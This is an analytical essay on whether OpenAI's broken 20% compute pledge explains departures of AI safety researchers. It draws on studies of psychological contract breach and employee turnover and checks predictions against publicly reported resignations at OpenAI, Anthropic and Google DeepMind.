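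Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley compared broken, kept and exceeded promises in *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding* (2014). In the first experiments, students imagined that a friend had promised them feedback on an essay, or recalled a friend who had broken, kept or exceeded a promise, according to Big Think's *Why you should be skeptical of a new study*. In another experiment, 60 students could earn money for each of up to 40 puzzles solved, but didn't have time to finish them all, according to Chicago Booth's *You Are a Work in Progress*. Each had a partner who promised to solve 10, and the researchers had secretly told the partners to solve 5, 10 or 15.

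Students were happier when their partner delivered the promised 10 than when they got only 5, but no happier with 15 than with 10. They thought partners who broke their promises had made less effort, but didn't notice that partners who delivered 15 had made more. A chart in Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* shows happiness on a scale from −5 to 5, with ratings of about 4 for a kept promise, 3 for an exceeded one and −3 for a broken one. When participants thought back later, the ratings were about 3, 3.5 and −2.

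Receiving 15 puzzles pleased people about as much as receiving 10, which suggests that they judged the help against the promise rather than only by its amount. But nobody in these groups received 5 puzzles from a partner who had promised nothing, so the result doesn't show whether a broken promise does more harm than no promise. The students with a broken promise also earned less, because they had fewer finished puzzles to be paid for.

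Big Think objects that the tasks, which involved counting zeros in tables of numbers, were artificial, and that strangers who will never meet again have little reason to care how they treat each other. This is a good reason to doubt that extra effort goes unnoticed between colleagues, who may remember a favour for years, but a weaker reason to ignore the reaction to broken promises. People were annoyed when a stranger fell short on a pointless favour, and they would probably care at least as much if the favour was important to them.

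Gneezy and Epley also compared promises with expectations. According to TIME, participants were happier when someone exceeded their expectations than when someone only met them, but exceeding a promise made them no happier than keeping it. The abstract, reposted by CME Outfitters, attributes this pattern to people overvaluing kept promises. That complicates the case against empty pledges. If people place extra value on a kept promise, losing that extra value explains part of the drop from a kept promise to a broken one, and someone who received a broken promise may be no worse off than someone who received none.

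The most realistic evidence concerns pay. In *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?*, Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2010) needed people to catalogue the library of an economics chair at a German university, and ran the job as an experiment without telling the workers. Posters advertised one six-hour day of work at a projected €15 an hour. Just before work started, the researchers told some workers they would get €15, some €10, and others €20. They gave no reason, and nobody asked for one.

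The 68 workers typed book details into computers that logged every entry. The baseline group, on €15, entered an average of 219 books, as did those on €20. Those cut to €10 entered 173, or 21% fewer. They trailed the baseline group by 13 books in the first 90 minutes and still by 10 in the last 90, so their annoyance, if that was the cause, lasted most of the day. They made fewer mistakes, with about 90% of their entries faultless against 84% in the baseline group, but this made up for only part of the lost output.

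The €10 wage was above the roughly €8 that German student assistants usually earned, and close to the average of about €10.50 that these workers had earned in previous jobs. Paying €5 more than the projected wage produced no extra work, so much of the drop in work probably happened because the pay fell short of the projected wage, rather than because of the amount itself.

But the experiment doesn't prove it. Kube and colleagues discuss the possibility that higher pay increases effort only up to the wage workers consider fair. If the workers thought €13 was fair, €10 would reduce their effort even without an announcement, while €15 and €20 would have the same effect. Another experiment by the same researchers, with a starting wage of €12, found no significant gain from a 20% raise, but that result is weak evidence about wages below €12.

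The researchers could have tested how much of the drop the announcement of €15 caused by adding a fourth group. They could have recruited these workers without naming a wage and told them on arrival that the job paid €10. If this group had entered about 219 books, that would have meant the announcement caused the whole drop, and if it had entered about 173, that the announcement caused none of it. A recruitment poster offering €10 would not have worked as well, because it would have attracted different applicants.

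The poster also did not make a promise. The researchers chose the word "projected" (*voraussichtlich* in German) to set expectations without deceiving anyone. Strictly speaking, the result shows what happens when an employer disappoints an expectation it deliberately created, though economists often cite it as evidence about broken trust.

The table sets out which designs include a group with the same delivery and no promise.

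| Study | Participants | What varied | Same delivery with no promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues | Temporary workers | Promises and deliveries in their jobs | Only as an estimate from the regression |
| Montes and Zweig, scenarios | 558 students, then 441 employees | Promises and deliveries of an imaginary employer | Yes, but participants only imagined it |
| Montes and Zweig, real jobs | 383 employees | Promises and deliveries in their jobs | Only as a statistical estimate |
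| Robinson | 125 new managers | How much breach they perceived | No |
| Gneezy and Epley | Students and others | Broken, kept or exceeded promises | No |
| Kube and colleagues | 68 library workers | Pay below, at or above the announced wage | No |

The only direct tests found evidence against the claim that a broken promise does more harm than no promise, and they used imaginary employers. Experiments with real work and real money found strong reactions to a shortfall, but they don't show how people would have reacted if they had received the same thing without an announcement.

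### From wages and training to a pledge of compute

The 20% pledge was explicit, numerical and public, and it promised resources for a cause. None of the studies tested a promise with all of these features, so how well their results apply to the pledge depends on which feature one considers.

Montes and Zweig's main finding probably applies well to AI labs. Even without a pledge, a team with 1% or 2% of a lab's compute would have had many of the same frustrations, including cancelled experiments and lost arguments with product teams. Blaming all of the Superalignment team's discontent on the broken promise almost certainly overstates the promise's role.

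A specific figure should make a promise matter somewhat more, because an employee can't explain away a shortfall from 20% as easily as one from a vaguer promise. The library experiment is the closest match in this respect, since the workers had a figure in euros and knew at once how far below it they were. The scenarios may have included equally clear promises, but their readers had not planned anything around them. A team that spends two months designing a study for 1,000 chips and gets 100 has lost two months that a team with no pledge would have spent on something smaller.

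The equations above leave out the harm of acting on a promise before the shortfall is known. Lambert's temporary workers may have had few plans to abandon. A researcher who turned down another job because of the pledge had much more to lose, and an employer that promised nothing could not have caused that loss.

The size of the gap matters too. The library workers lost a third of the announced wage and the puzzle solvers lost half of the promised help. Kahn's sources described a much larger shortfall, though it is hard to give a figure because it is unclear what the 20% was a share of. A straight line fitted to data from ordinary jobs would underestimate the reaction if large gaps cause disproportionate anger, and overestimate it if people stop distinguishing between gaps once they are large enough.

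Publicity could matter more than any of this, but no experiment has tested its effect. If staff at a lab with no pledge complain that safety research is short of chips, a journalist may treat it as an internal budget dispute. After OpenAI's pledge, the same complaint led to a Fortune headline about the company breaking its 20% promise. Outsiders could judge the company against its pledge, so breaking it could harm the company's reputation even if it made the team no angrier. Staff elsewhere in the company would also have read the article.

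The studies are weakest on promises to support a cause. Their promises concerned things the employee would receive herself, such as pay, training, benefits or solved puzzles. Once she has the training, it makes little difference whether anyone promised it. Safety researchers need this year's chips from their executives, but they also need to know how those executives will act in situations that haven't come up yet, such as a test result that gives reason to delay a profitable model. From a small allocation, researchers can learn that safety research ranks low in the budget. If the allocation also breaks a pledge, they learn that these executives' public commitments are unreliable, including the ones about delays.

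The puzzle experiments offer a little support for this. According to TIME, people who received less than someone had promised saw that person as more selfish and less fair. Such judgements of character can influence how someone hears the next promise. But a partner who gives no help at all can also look selfish, and the experiments included no such partner for comparison.

The middle column of the earlier table is the best guess of the three. The shortage probably did most of the damage, and the promise probably added some. A large public pledge to a cause could well add more damage than Montes and Zweig found for ordinary inducements, but that is a judgement based on the nature of the promise, and no one has measured it.

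### What the pledge gains before it fails

Comparisons that assume a lab delivers the same resources with or without a pledge do not account for how a pledge can change how much the lab delivers and who works there.

A team can cite a public pledge in budget meetings, so executives who would have given it 2% of compute might give it 7% to avoid embarrassment, still far short of the promised 20%. In the middle column, a 20% promise lowers satisfaction by 4 points and each extra percentage point of compute raises it by 1, so the pledge leaves the team happier if it raises delivery by more than 4 percentage points. A team that was promised 20% and gets 7% scores 47, against 46 for a team with 2% and no promise. Under the difference-score equation, the lab would have to deliver more than 22% to make up for a 20% pledge. If promises have no effect, any increase is an improvement. The extra chips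 help the research in every column.

OpenAI's pledge doesn't seem to have given the team much leverage, judging by the refused requests that Kahn's sources described. But nobody knows how much compute the team would have received without the pledge. It might have received less, in which case even a broken pledge helped the work.

The pledge was also useful to the company for keeping staff, as Leike acknowledged. This benefit comes early, because people accept offers and turn down competitors while they still believe the promise, and the harm comes months later. An executive who cares mostly about this year's hiring may therefore find a doubtful pledge attractive even if it does more harm than good.

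A lab that breaks a pledge can lose a larger share of its safety team than if it had made no pledge, yet still keep more people. As an invented example, suppose that a lab with no pledge would have a safety team of 15, and that 3 of them would leave within the year. With the pledge, it attracts the same 15 and another 10 who come because of the promised compute. After the lab breaks the pledge, 3 of the original 15 still leave, along with 6 of the 10. Attrition is 36% instead of 20%, but 16 people remain instead of 12.

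| | No pledge | Broken pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Team at the start | 15 | 25 |
| Departures within a year | 3 | 9 |
| Departure rate | 20% | 36% |
| Team after a year | 12 | 16 |

The departure rate nearly doubles, mainly because the pledge attracts people who care about the promised compute and so have more reason to leave without it, though an outsider would reasonably conclude that the broken pledge had driven people away. The lab still ends the year with 4 more researchers than it would have had without the pledge, and 9 others worked there for part of the year. Its team would end up smaller only if the broken pledge also drove out more than 4 of the 12 who would have stayed anyway.

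This calculation is from the lab's side, and most of the harm falls on the 10 recruits. They gave up other jobs for compute that didn't arrive, and the 6 who left had to start again elsewhere. The 4 who stayed may have had fewer options by then. A lab that never made the pledge would have had a smaller team, but those 10 people could have chosen their jobs with an accurate idea of the resources on offer.

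## Who leaves after a breach, when, and what the others do

A researcher who joined a lab for promised chips and never got them can resign, complain, wait, or stay and do less. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman sorted people's responses to failing firms and states into exit, voice and loyalty. *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) uses a four-way version that includes neglect for employees whose job satisfaction is falling.

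| Response | Meaning | What a safety researcher might do |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Leaving, or trying to | Answer a recruiter's message, then resign |
| Voice | Trying to get the problem fixed | Take the chip count to an executive, or sign an open letter |
| Loyalty | Waiting in the hope that things improve | Run smaller experiments until the next quarterly budget |
| Neglect | Staying but putting in less | Stop volunteering to review other teams' launches |

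One person can do several of these in turn, or two at once.

In *The Impact of Psychological Contract Violations on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, Turnley and Feldman (1999) surveyed more than 800 managers. Some were new to the workforce, some worked abroad or in international business, and some worked at firms that were downsizing or restructuring. Managers who reported more broken promises also reported more exit, voice and neglect, and less loyalty. Those at restructuring firms reported the most frequent and most serious breaches, especially over job security, pay and advancement.

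Situational factors, such as whether a manager had attractive jobs to go to, altered the link between broken promises and exit, but not the links with voice, loyalty or neglect. This is probably because good alternatives make it easier for an aggrieved manager to leave, whereas complaining or slacking off doesn't require another job to go to.

In this study, "exit" apparently meant how much the managers wanted or were trying to leave, and many of them may never have left. Jayaweera and colleagues' meta-analysis lists the study with a correlation of .38 between breach and turnover intention, and no figure for actual turnover.

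### Wanting to leave and leaving

*Turnover Contagion*, a 2009 paper by Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, traces modern research on quitting to a 1958 book by James March and Herbert Simon. March and Simon thought that whether people leave depends on how desirable and how easy leaving seems. A breach makes leaving more desirable but doesn't make another job easier to find, so it should predict the wish to leave better than actual departures.

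A rough estimate of the second link multiplies two correlations:

correlation of breach with leaving ≈ correlation of breach with the wish to leave × correlation of the wish to leave with leaving

In the pooled surveys, breach correlates at .32 with wanting to leave, before any correction for measurement noise. A bank that Felps and colleagues studied provides a figure that approximates the correlation between wanting to leave and quitting. Employees' job searching there correlated at .45 with whether they quit over the next two years. That is probably a little high, since earlier research that Felps and colleagues cite suggests searching predicts quitting better than intentions do. Multiplying the two correlations gives an estimate of .14 for the correlation between breach and quitting. If the second correlation were .35, the estimate would be .11.

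The estimate assumes that breach makes people leave only by making them want to leave, and that the bank's employees resemble those in the pooled surveys. Its weakest assumption is that nothing else, such as a bad manager, causes both the breach and the departure.

Jayaweera and colleagues' appendix lists the six samples in which researchers recorded who actually left, and four of those also measured the wish to leave. As a check, the third column multiplies each sample's own correlation for the wish to leave by .45.

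| Sample | Breach and the wish to leave | Estimate for leaving | Recorded for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and Rousseau's 128 graduates | .42 | .19 | .32 |
| Robinson's 125 managers | .38 | .17 | .20 |
| Bunderson's 283 medical professionals | .34 | .15 | .18 |
| 191 employees, 2005 study | .14 | .06 | −.02 |
| 151 employees, 2005 study | not measured | – | .04 |
| 6,001 air force staff | not measured | – | .09 |

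Breach predicted wanting to leave better than it predicted leaving in all four samples that have figures for both. The estimate is close to the recorded figure in two of them.

Weighting the appendix's six correlations for actual turnover by sample size gives about .10. The manuscript's doubtful pooled figure, .13 before correction, is roughly their simple average. Without the air force staff, who make up 87% of the people, the weighted figure rises to .14. Jayaweera and colleagues warn that the air force may not represent a national workforce.

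In people rather than correlations, the effect looks like this. If a share *p* of staff leaves in a normal year, and the chance of leaving rises in a straight line with breach, then

chance of leaving = *p* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × *z*

where *r* is the correlation of breach with leaving and *z* is how many standard deviations a person's perceived breach lies above the average. With *p* at 15% and *r* at .14, the half of a workforce that perceives more breach loses about 19% of its people in a year, against 11% for the other half. In a safety team of 25 whose members all sit one standard deviation above average, five would leave instead of the usual four.

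So the breach research predicts that most of a disappointed team will still be there a year later. One team's departures can hardly confirm or refute an effect of this size. A shortfall as large as the one Kahn's sources described might cause more people to leave, but few of the samples in this research can have included one that large.

Part of the gap arises because leaving is a yes-or-no event and few people leave in any one year, which limits how strongly it can correlate with anything measured on a scale. If 15% of a workforce left, and they were exactly the 15% who most wanted to, the correlation between wanting to leave and leaving would still be only about .65. An employee who wants to leave at the start of an eighteen-month study and goes two years later also counts as a stayer.

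### Offers, the economy, shares and age

Jayaweera and colleagues tested whether employees respond differently to breach in good and bad economies. They matched each sample to its country's inflation and unemployment rates in the year of data collection. In their published abstract, which covers 134 studies, they report that both rates changed the strength of the link between breach and "turnover", which sounds like people leaving. In the manuscript, however, they analysed the wish to leave (61 samples) separately from actual leaving (six samples). The abstract of their companion paper, *Moderating effects of national culture on the psychological contract breach and outcome*, groups both as "turnover (actual and intended)". In either case, nearly all of the evidence concerns intentions.

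Jayaweera and colleagues found that the link between breach and the wish to leave was stronger where unemployment was high and weaker where inflation was high. Each rate accounted for about a tenth of the variation between samples. Inflation also had a statistically significant effect on the link between breach and actual leaving, but it explained almost none of the variation. The effect of unemployment on that link was not significant. It is reported as .74 in the text and .04 in a table, and only .74 fits the 55% of explained variation reported in the table. Neither figure means much, because there were only six samples, of very unequal size.

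For someone who trains large AI models, the job offers she receives are a better measure of her prospects than national unemployment. In *Understanding voluntary turnover*, Lee, Gerhart and colleagues (2008) drew attention to offers that people receive without looking for them, and a well-known researcher at a leading lab probably gets many. If so, she can already leave easily, and a breach only has to make leaving seem more desirable.

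Unvested shares can also make leaving harder. AI labs often pay partly in equity that vests over several years, so employees get the shares only if they still work there on certain dates. Felps and colleagues use the term job embeddedness for the ties that hold people in a job, including what they would sacrifice by leaving. They did not measure unvested shares, so applying the idea to equity is an inference. If a researcher has $100,000 of shares vesting each quarter, resigning a week before a vesting date costs her $100,000 more than resigning a week after it, so she may well wait. A rival that wants her sooner can offer its own shares to make up the loss.

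Older and longer-serving employees quit less often. Felps and colleagues followed 8,663 employees of a large American operator of golf and country clubs for eighteen months, and 2,001 of them quit. If the published coefficients are effects per standard deviation, one standard deviation more service (nearly seven years) cut the odds of quitting by about 46%, and one standard deviation more age (fourteen years) cut them by about 37%. One standard deviation more job satisfaction cut them by only 5%. Among the bank's 234 employees, older people also quit less often, but length of service had no significant effect.

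### The event that starts the decision

These factors help to show who might leave but not when. Lee and Mitchell (1994), in *An Alternative Approach*, proposed that people decide to quit by several distinct paths, most of which begin with a shock. They later defined a shock as "a particular, jarring event that initiates the psychological analyses involved in quitting a job". The event can be good news, such as an unexpected job offer.

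| Path | What sets it off | What the employee does | Example in a safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A shock that matches a plan she already has | Carries out the plan, even if she likes her job | She had long ago decided to go if the lab closed her team, and it does |
| 2 | A shock that clashes with her values or goals | Leaves without considering another job | The lab launches a model before she has finished testing it, and she resigns with nothing lined up |
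| 3 | A similar shock that also makes her job look worse than others | Compares alternatives and takes a better one | Her manager resigns, and she compares the lab with a rival that has more chips for her |
| 4 | No shock, only growing dissatisfaction | Leaves, with or without a job search | After a year of refused requests, she has had enough |

A compute shortfall doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The first refused request would hardly jar anyone used to budget meetings, and a slow shortage looks more like the fourth path. But a long shortage can also affect how the team reacts to a later shock. If an executive who supported the team leaves, researchers with plenty of chips may be sorry to see him go, while those refused chips for six months may decide the lab will never keep its word.

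Much of the evidence comes from nurses. For *An unfolding model of voluntary employee turnover*, Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (1996) interviewed nurses who had recently quit and sent out a survey. The answers generally supported the model, though several departures fitted none of its paths clearly. *Mapping the decision to quit*, a later test among British nurses, describes the model as retrospective and little tested. Holtom and Inderrieden (2006) cite a study of several industries in which a shock, rather than accumulated dissatisfaction, immediately preceded more than 60% of voluntary departures.

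The 60% figure comes from a study of people who left, so it doesn't show how many of those who stayed had been through a similar event in the same year. If that share was also 60%, shocks wouldn't explain why some people left and others stayed.

### How departures spread

A colleague's departure can be the shock. Felps and colleagues argue that people who are unsure whether to leave look at what their coworkers are doing, as they do with other risky choices. A researcher who hears that two teammates have interviews next week may start to think of leaving as normal.

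Felps and colleagues tested this in 1,037 departments of the club operator and the 45 branches of the bank. In both companies, the average embeddedness score of a department or branch predicted whether an individual quit, after controlling for that person's own embeddedness, satisfaction and commitment. The average satisfaction and commitment of co-workers did not add significantly to the prediction.

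Felps and colleagues also asked employees at the bank whether they had done any of ten things in the past year, such as revising a résumé, going to an interview or talking to co-workers about getting a new job. Employees in branches with less embedded staff did more of this and were more likely to quit. Co-workers' embeddedness no longer had a significant effect on quitting once the researchers controlled for co-workers' job searching, which suggests that quitting spread through job searching.

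They estimate that having colleagues who were one standard deviation more embedded cut a person's annual chance of quitting from 15.4% to 8.5% at the clubs and from 12.9% to 4.2% at the bank. The drop at the clubs looks too large, because the printed coefficient of −.19 implies a fall only to about 13%. The bank's coefficient implies a fall to about 5.6%, closer to the reported figure. They speculate that the effect was stronger at the bank because its branches are small and staff there mostly see each other. A safety team of 25 is more like a bank branch than a country club department.

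Felps and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what employees saw or heard their colleagues do. People in the same branch also share a manager, and a bad one could lead them all to look for other jobs without any contagion. *The turnover contagion process*, a later review, says there is abundant evidence that turnover leads to more turnover, but the same problem arises whenever colleagues share a reason to leave.

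When a safety team loses its promised compute, the loss affects everyone on the team. Several resignations in a month could mean that each one prompted the next, or that everyone was reacting to the same shortage. Looking at the leavers' friends on other teams, who never expected any of the compute, would help distinguish the two. If those friends also begin to leave, contagion is the more likely explanation.

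### Five predictions for a safety team

The predictions below concern a team that has received much less compute than its lab pledged. They were written after two leaders of OpenAI's team resigned within days of each other in May 2024, so matching the events of that week is weak evidence for them, and it matters more whether a prediction could fail.

1. **The people with the best outside offers leave first.** In most teams these are the leaders and the best-known researchers. The prediction rests on their offers, because age and length of service would tend to keep senior people in place. It fails if junior staff go first, or if researchers with many offers leave no sooner than those with few. Press reports are a poor test, since journalists write about famous people who resign and rarely about a research engineer in her second year. A full staff list with leaving dates would be much better.

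2. **Departures bunch after a jarring event rather than starting with the first shortfall.** If a team of 25 lost 15% of its members a year at random, three or more would leave in a given month about once in 250 months, and the chance of such a month at some point in a year would be about 5%. A month like that therefore suggests a common trigger, although among twenty such teams the odds are better than even that one would have such a month by luck. A steady trickle beginning with the first refused request would count against the prediction, as would a cluster with no event before it. Because something notable happens at an AI lab most weeks, the test is fair only if someone picks the events before looking at the leaving dates. Closing the team is an especially weak trigger to rely on, since it can push people out whether or not the lab ever broke a promise.

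3. **Some people protest before they go.** Turnley and Feldman's 1999 survey found more voice as well as more exit, but it doesn't show that the same managers did both, or in that order. The prediction fails if those who left had never raised the shortage with anyone in charge, or if the protesters stayed and the silent ones resigned. The survey also suggests a less obvious test. Because outside alternatives changed exit but not voice, researchers without offers should complain about as often as those with them. Outsiders will see little of this, since most complaints stay inside the company and exit agreements can discourage people from describing them later.

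4. **Leavers continue the same work elsewhere, at a rival lab or outside the industry.** Someone who joined for the cause and blames the lab has no reason to give up the cause. None of the turnover studies above tested this, so it rests on the idea of ideological currency alone. It fails if many leavers take unrelated jobs. Moves to rival labs are weak support, because those labs hire most kinds of AI researcher. The fair comparison is with product engineers who left the same lab in the same year. If they ended up doing safety work about as often, the destination reflects the job market and not the breach.

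5. **Some people stay and do less.** Turnley and Feldman (2000), in *Re-examining the effects of psychological contract violations*, examined neglect of job duties and the withdrawal of voluntary help alongside the wish to quit. Jayaweera and colleagues list the study with a correlation of .48 between breach and the wish to leave, and .46 each for poorer performance and less voluntary help. The last two are about twice the pooled averages. The Chinese hospital staff, who did slightly more for patients after an ideological breach, point the other way, and a safety researcher might cut back on favours to the company while working as hard as ever on her own research. Fewer papers wouldn't prove neglect, because a team with fewer chips will publish less however hard it works. Tasks that need no chips, such as mentoring new staff or reviewing another team's launch plans, are a better measure.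 The prediction fails if people who perceive a breach keep doing as much of that work as colleagues who don't.

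## Departures from AI labs checked against the predictions

The best public count of departing safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), published that August, reports his estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and about 16 were left. He described a slow, steady exodus over the year, with people "sort of individually giving up".

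Kokotajlo's group of 30 was wider than the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it in May. His group seems to include policy and governance staff, like Kokotajlo himself, who were never due any of the promised compute.

The count has obvious weaknesses. Kokotajlo had quit in protest, he decided who counted as working on AGI safety, and he had been gone for four months, so he must have learned of the later departures secondhand. Still, the names in public reports roughly support his count. Goldman lists eight people who left after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May: the cofounder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) adds Cullen O'Keefe of the governance team, and beSpacific's *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now* adds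 William Saunders. Including Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo, there are 13 names, while the count implies 14 departures. Kokotajlo published no list, so these may not be exactly the people he counted.

### Could ordinary turnover explain the loss?

Some of the 30 would have left in any year. To see how many, suppose that each person decides independently and has the same chance *p* of leaving between January and August 2024. If a share *a* of staff leaves in a normal year, then

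*p* = 1 − (1 − *a*)^(8/12)

and the chance that at least 14 of the 30 leave is

P = Σ C(30, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(30 − *k*), summed from *k* = 14 to 30

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 30.

The result depends on *a*, and OpenAI publishes no attrition rate for its researchers. One of two available substitutes comes from Nielsen and colleagues' survey of American university alumni, in which 114 of 786 people (14.5%) left their jobs voluntarily within a year. Nielsen and colleagues have no stake in how AI labs look, but most of the people they surveyed had ordinary jobs.

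The other substitute comes from Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI for just over a year. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that he was "in the top 30% by tenure" when he left, and reports that the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in that time. His ranking mostly reflects hiring. Thirty per cent of 3,000 is 900, so about 900 of the roughly 1,000 people there when he arrived had stayed, and about 10% had left. French-Owen had no apparent reason to misstate his ranking, but the numbers are rounded, and if he was in the top 25%, the loss was 25%. The figures also cover the whole company and a later period than Kokotajlo's count.

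| Attrition in a normal year | Expected departures out of 30 in eight months | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (French-Owen's figures) | 2.0 | 1 in 450 million |
| 14.5% (university alumni) | 3.0 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 25% (French-Owen's figures, read generously) | 5.2 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 40% | 8.7 | 1 in 34 |
| 50% | 11.1 | 1 in 5.5 |

Normal attrition would have to be about 42% a year for the chance of this many departures to reach 1 in 20. Kokotajlo gave approximate figures, but even if the true numbers were 28 people and 18 remaining, the chance at 14.5% attrition would be only 1 in 4,500.

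The weakest assumption is that people decided to leave independently of one another. Rosie Campbell, another OpenAI researcher, resigned citing a change in workplace culture since many pivotal staff had departed, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. If one exit makes the next more likely, large losses are much less surprising. A correlation of .1 between colleagues' decisions would roughly double the standard deviation of the number of leavers. At 14.5% attrition, 14 departures would then be 3.4 standard deviations above the expected 3, instead of 6.7. That is still unlikely enough to make ordinary turnover a poor explanation, so something the group had in common probably led people to leave.

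Many of those who left had a shortage of compute in common, but the survey research on breach predicts a much smaller loss. Its pooled correlations suggested that a safety team of 25 with a fairly strong sense of breach would lose five people in a year (20%) instead of four. Kokotajlo's group shrank at a rate that would remove about 61% in a year. Either a large broken promise about a cause makes people far more likely to leave than the breaches in those surveys did, or they left mostly for other reasons.

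### The reasons people gave

Of these leavers, only Leike publicly linked his resignation to a lack of compute, and he also blamed years of disagreement over priorities. Miles Brundage came closest to repeating Leike's complaint. He led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised the company and outsiders on preparing for AGI, and left in October 2024 after more than six years. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) quotes him on corner-cutting in "investment in preventing the catastrophic risks on the horizon", but he was writing about AI companies in general.

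A larger group had lost trust in the company's leaders. Kokotajlo said so in a statement that Salib quotes. He also told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition to a Californian AI safety bill was in some sense "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, as he saw it, AI companies would evaluate long-term risks and make voluntary commitments, which would then serve as a template for laws. His complaint resembles a psychological contract breach because he believed the company had abandoned a plan it had agreed on with him, but the complaint was not about chips.

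Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, left in May 2024. In her announcement, quoted by Fortune (2024), she wrote that tech companies can sow division among people who raise concerns and so disempower them. Saunders told The Atlantic that AI companies were behaving in a way "really not in the public interest". Markov gave his reasons only in his 2025 court declaration, where he called OpenAI's charter a smoke screen.

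Others left over particular policies. Brundage left mainly because OpenAI was increasingly restricting what he could publish and because he wanted to be independent, since people dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype. OpenAI disbanded his team as he left and moved its staff to other teams. Meyer suspects he also had a more ordinary grievance, because newly hired senior staff had been taking over parts of his job, most recently his economics researchers. Suchir Balaji, who left in August 2024, objected to training on copyrighted data. Steven Adler, whose exit Fortune (2025) covered in January, thought the labs were taking a risky gamble in pursuing AGI.

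In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in a New York Times essay because OpenAI had started putting ads in ChatGPT. The company had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, Hitzig expected the company to break those promises because its business model "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She quit over a breach she thought was coming, which the standard model doesn't cover because it starts with a shortfall that has already happened.

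The most recent case at OpenAI is David Robinson, who left in early October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He disagreed with OpenAI's method, arguing that releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear is unsafe for more capable ones.

The last kind of reason for leaving is a better job or project. Sutskever started his own company. Schulman joined Anthropic, a rival lab that presents itself as safety-focused, to concentrate more on safe AI. Lilian Weng, who ran OpenAI's safety systems until 2024, left to cofound Thinking Machines Lab with former colleagues, as WIRED reported. Aleksander Madry, the former head of the team that tests models for catastrophic risks, left in May 2026 to work on how AI could transform the economy.

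Six of the eight people on Goldman's list gave no public reason in these reports. Kokotajlo suspected that they shared his worries, but said he couldn't speak for all of them. Of those who did explain why they left, only one mentioned compute, so the public statements offer little support for the idea that the broken 20% pledge caused the departures. The statements do fit a broader loss of trust, and the broken pledge may have been one of several reasons for it.

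OpenAI has also closed a team to which it had made no known pledge of resources. In February 2026 it dissolved the seven-person Mission Alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to keep AGI development true to the company's founding mission. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, told the newsletter Platformer that the research was "wrapping up" and became the company's chief futurist. By July he had left OpenAI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Nobody has published a count of how many of the other six stayed or left.

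### Protest without a broken resource pledge

At least four people have resigned in protest from labs that broke no resource pledges, so a broken pledge is not necessary for a protest resignation.

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter and planned to study poetry. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes his complaint of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and his fears about bioterrorism. In the quoted passages, he does not accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular promise.

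Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after about three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon didn't work on a safety team, so he hadn't been promised chips. He also didn't say that Anthropic had misled him about the race, and he seems to have concluded that the whole undertaking was wrong.

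Alex Turner spent more than two years on alignment at Google DeepMind and published his reasons for leaving in July 2026. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, Google had signed a Pentagon deal that Turner thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google replied that it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner answered that these commitments aren't binding.

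The newest account is by Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and quit around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that believing Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals makes it easy to justify compromises that keep the company ahead. One of his examples is Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. He also credits the company with real sacrifices, including moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work, so by his own account it was adding safety resources when he made his complaint.

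Turner and Zarkesh were unhappy about commitments that didn't concern chips or staff. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment could perceive its removal as a breach in the full sense, though Zarkesh doesn't say that it drew him there. Coxon and Sharma are clearer examples of leaving without a perceived breach, because neither mentioned a broken promise in the statements that journalists quoted. Either might have felt a breach without saying so, but the simplest reading is that people can resign in protest because they think the work is dangerous, whether or not their employer has kept its word.

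Breach may still contribute to departures even if many people leave without one. The only hint that people leave more often after a breach comes from comparing labs. Zarkesh writes, without giving figures, that few people leave Anthropic, whereas OpenAI lost nearly half of Kokotajlo's group in eight months. The difference is in the expected direction, but the two companies also differ in their leaders, their products and the people they attract.

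### The board crisis

The 2024 departures followed the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI, in which three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo had already been thinking of leaving, but he told Goldman, "That sort of sealed the deal."

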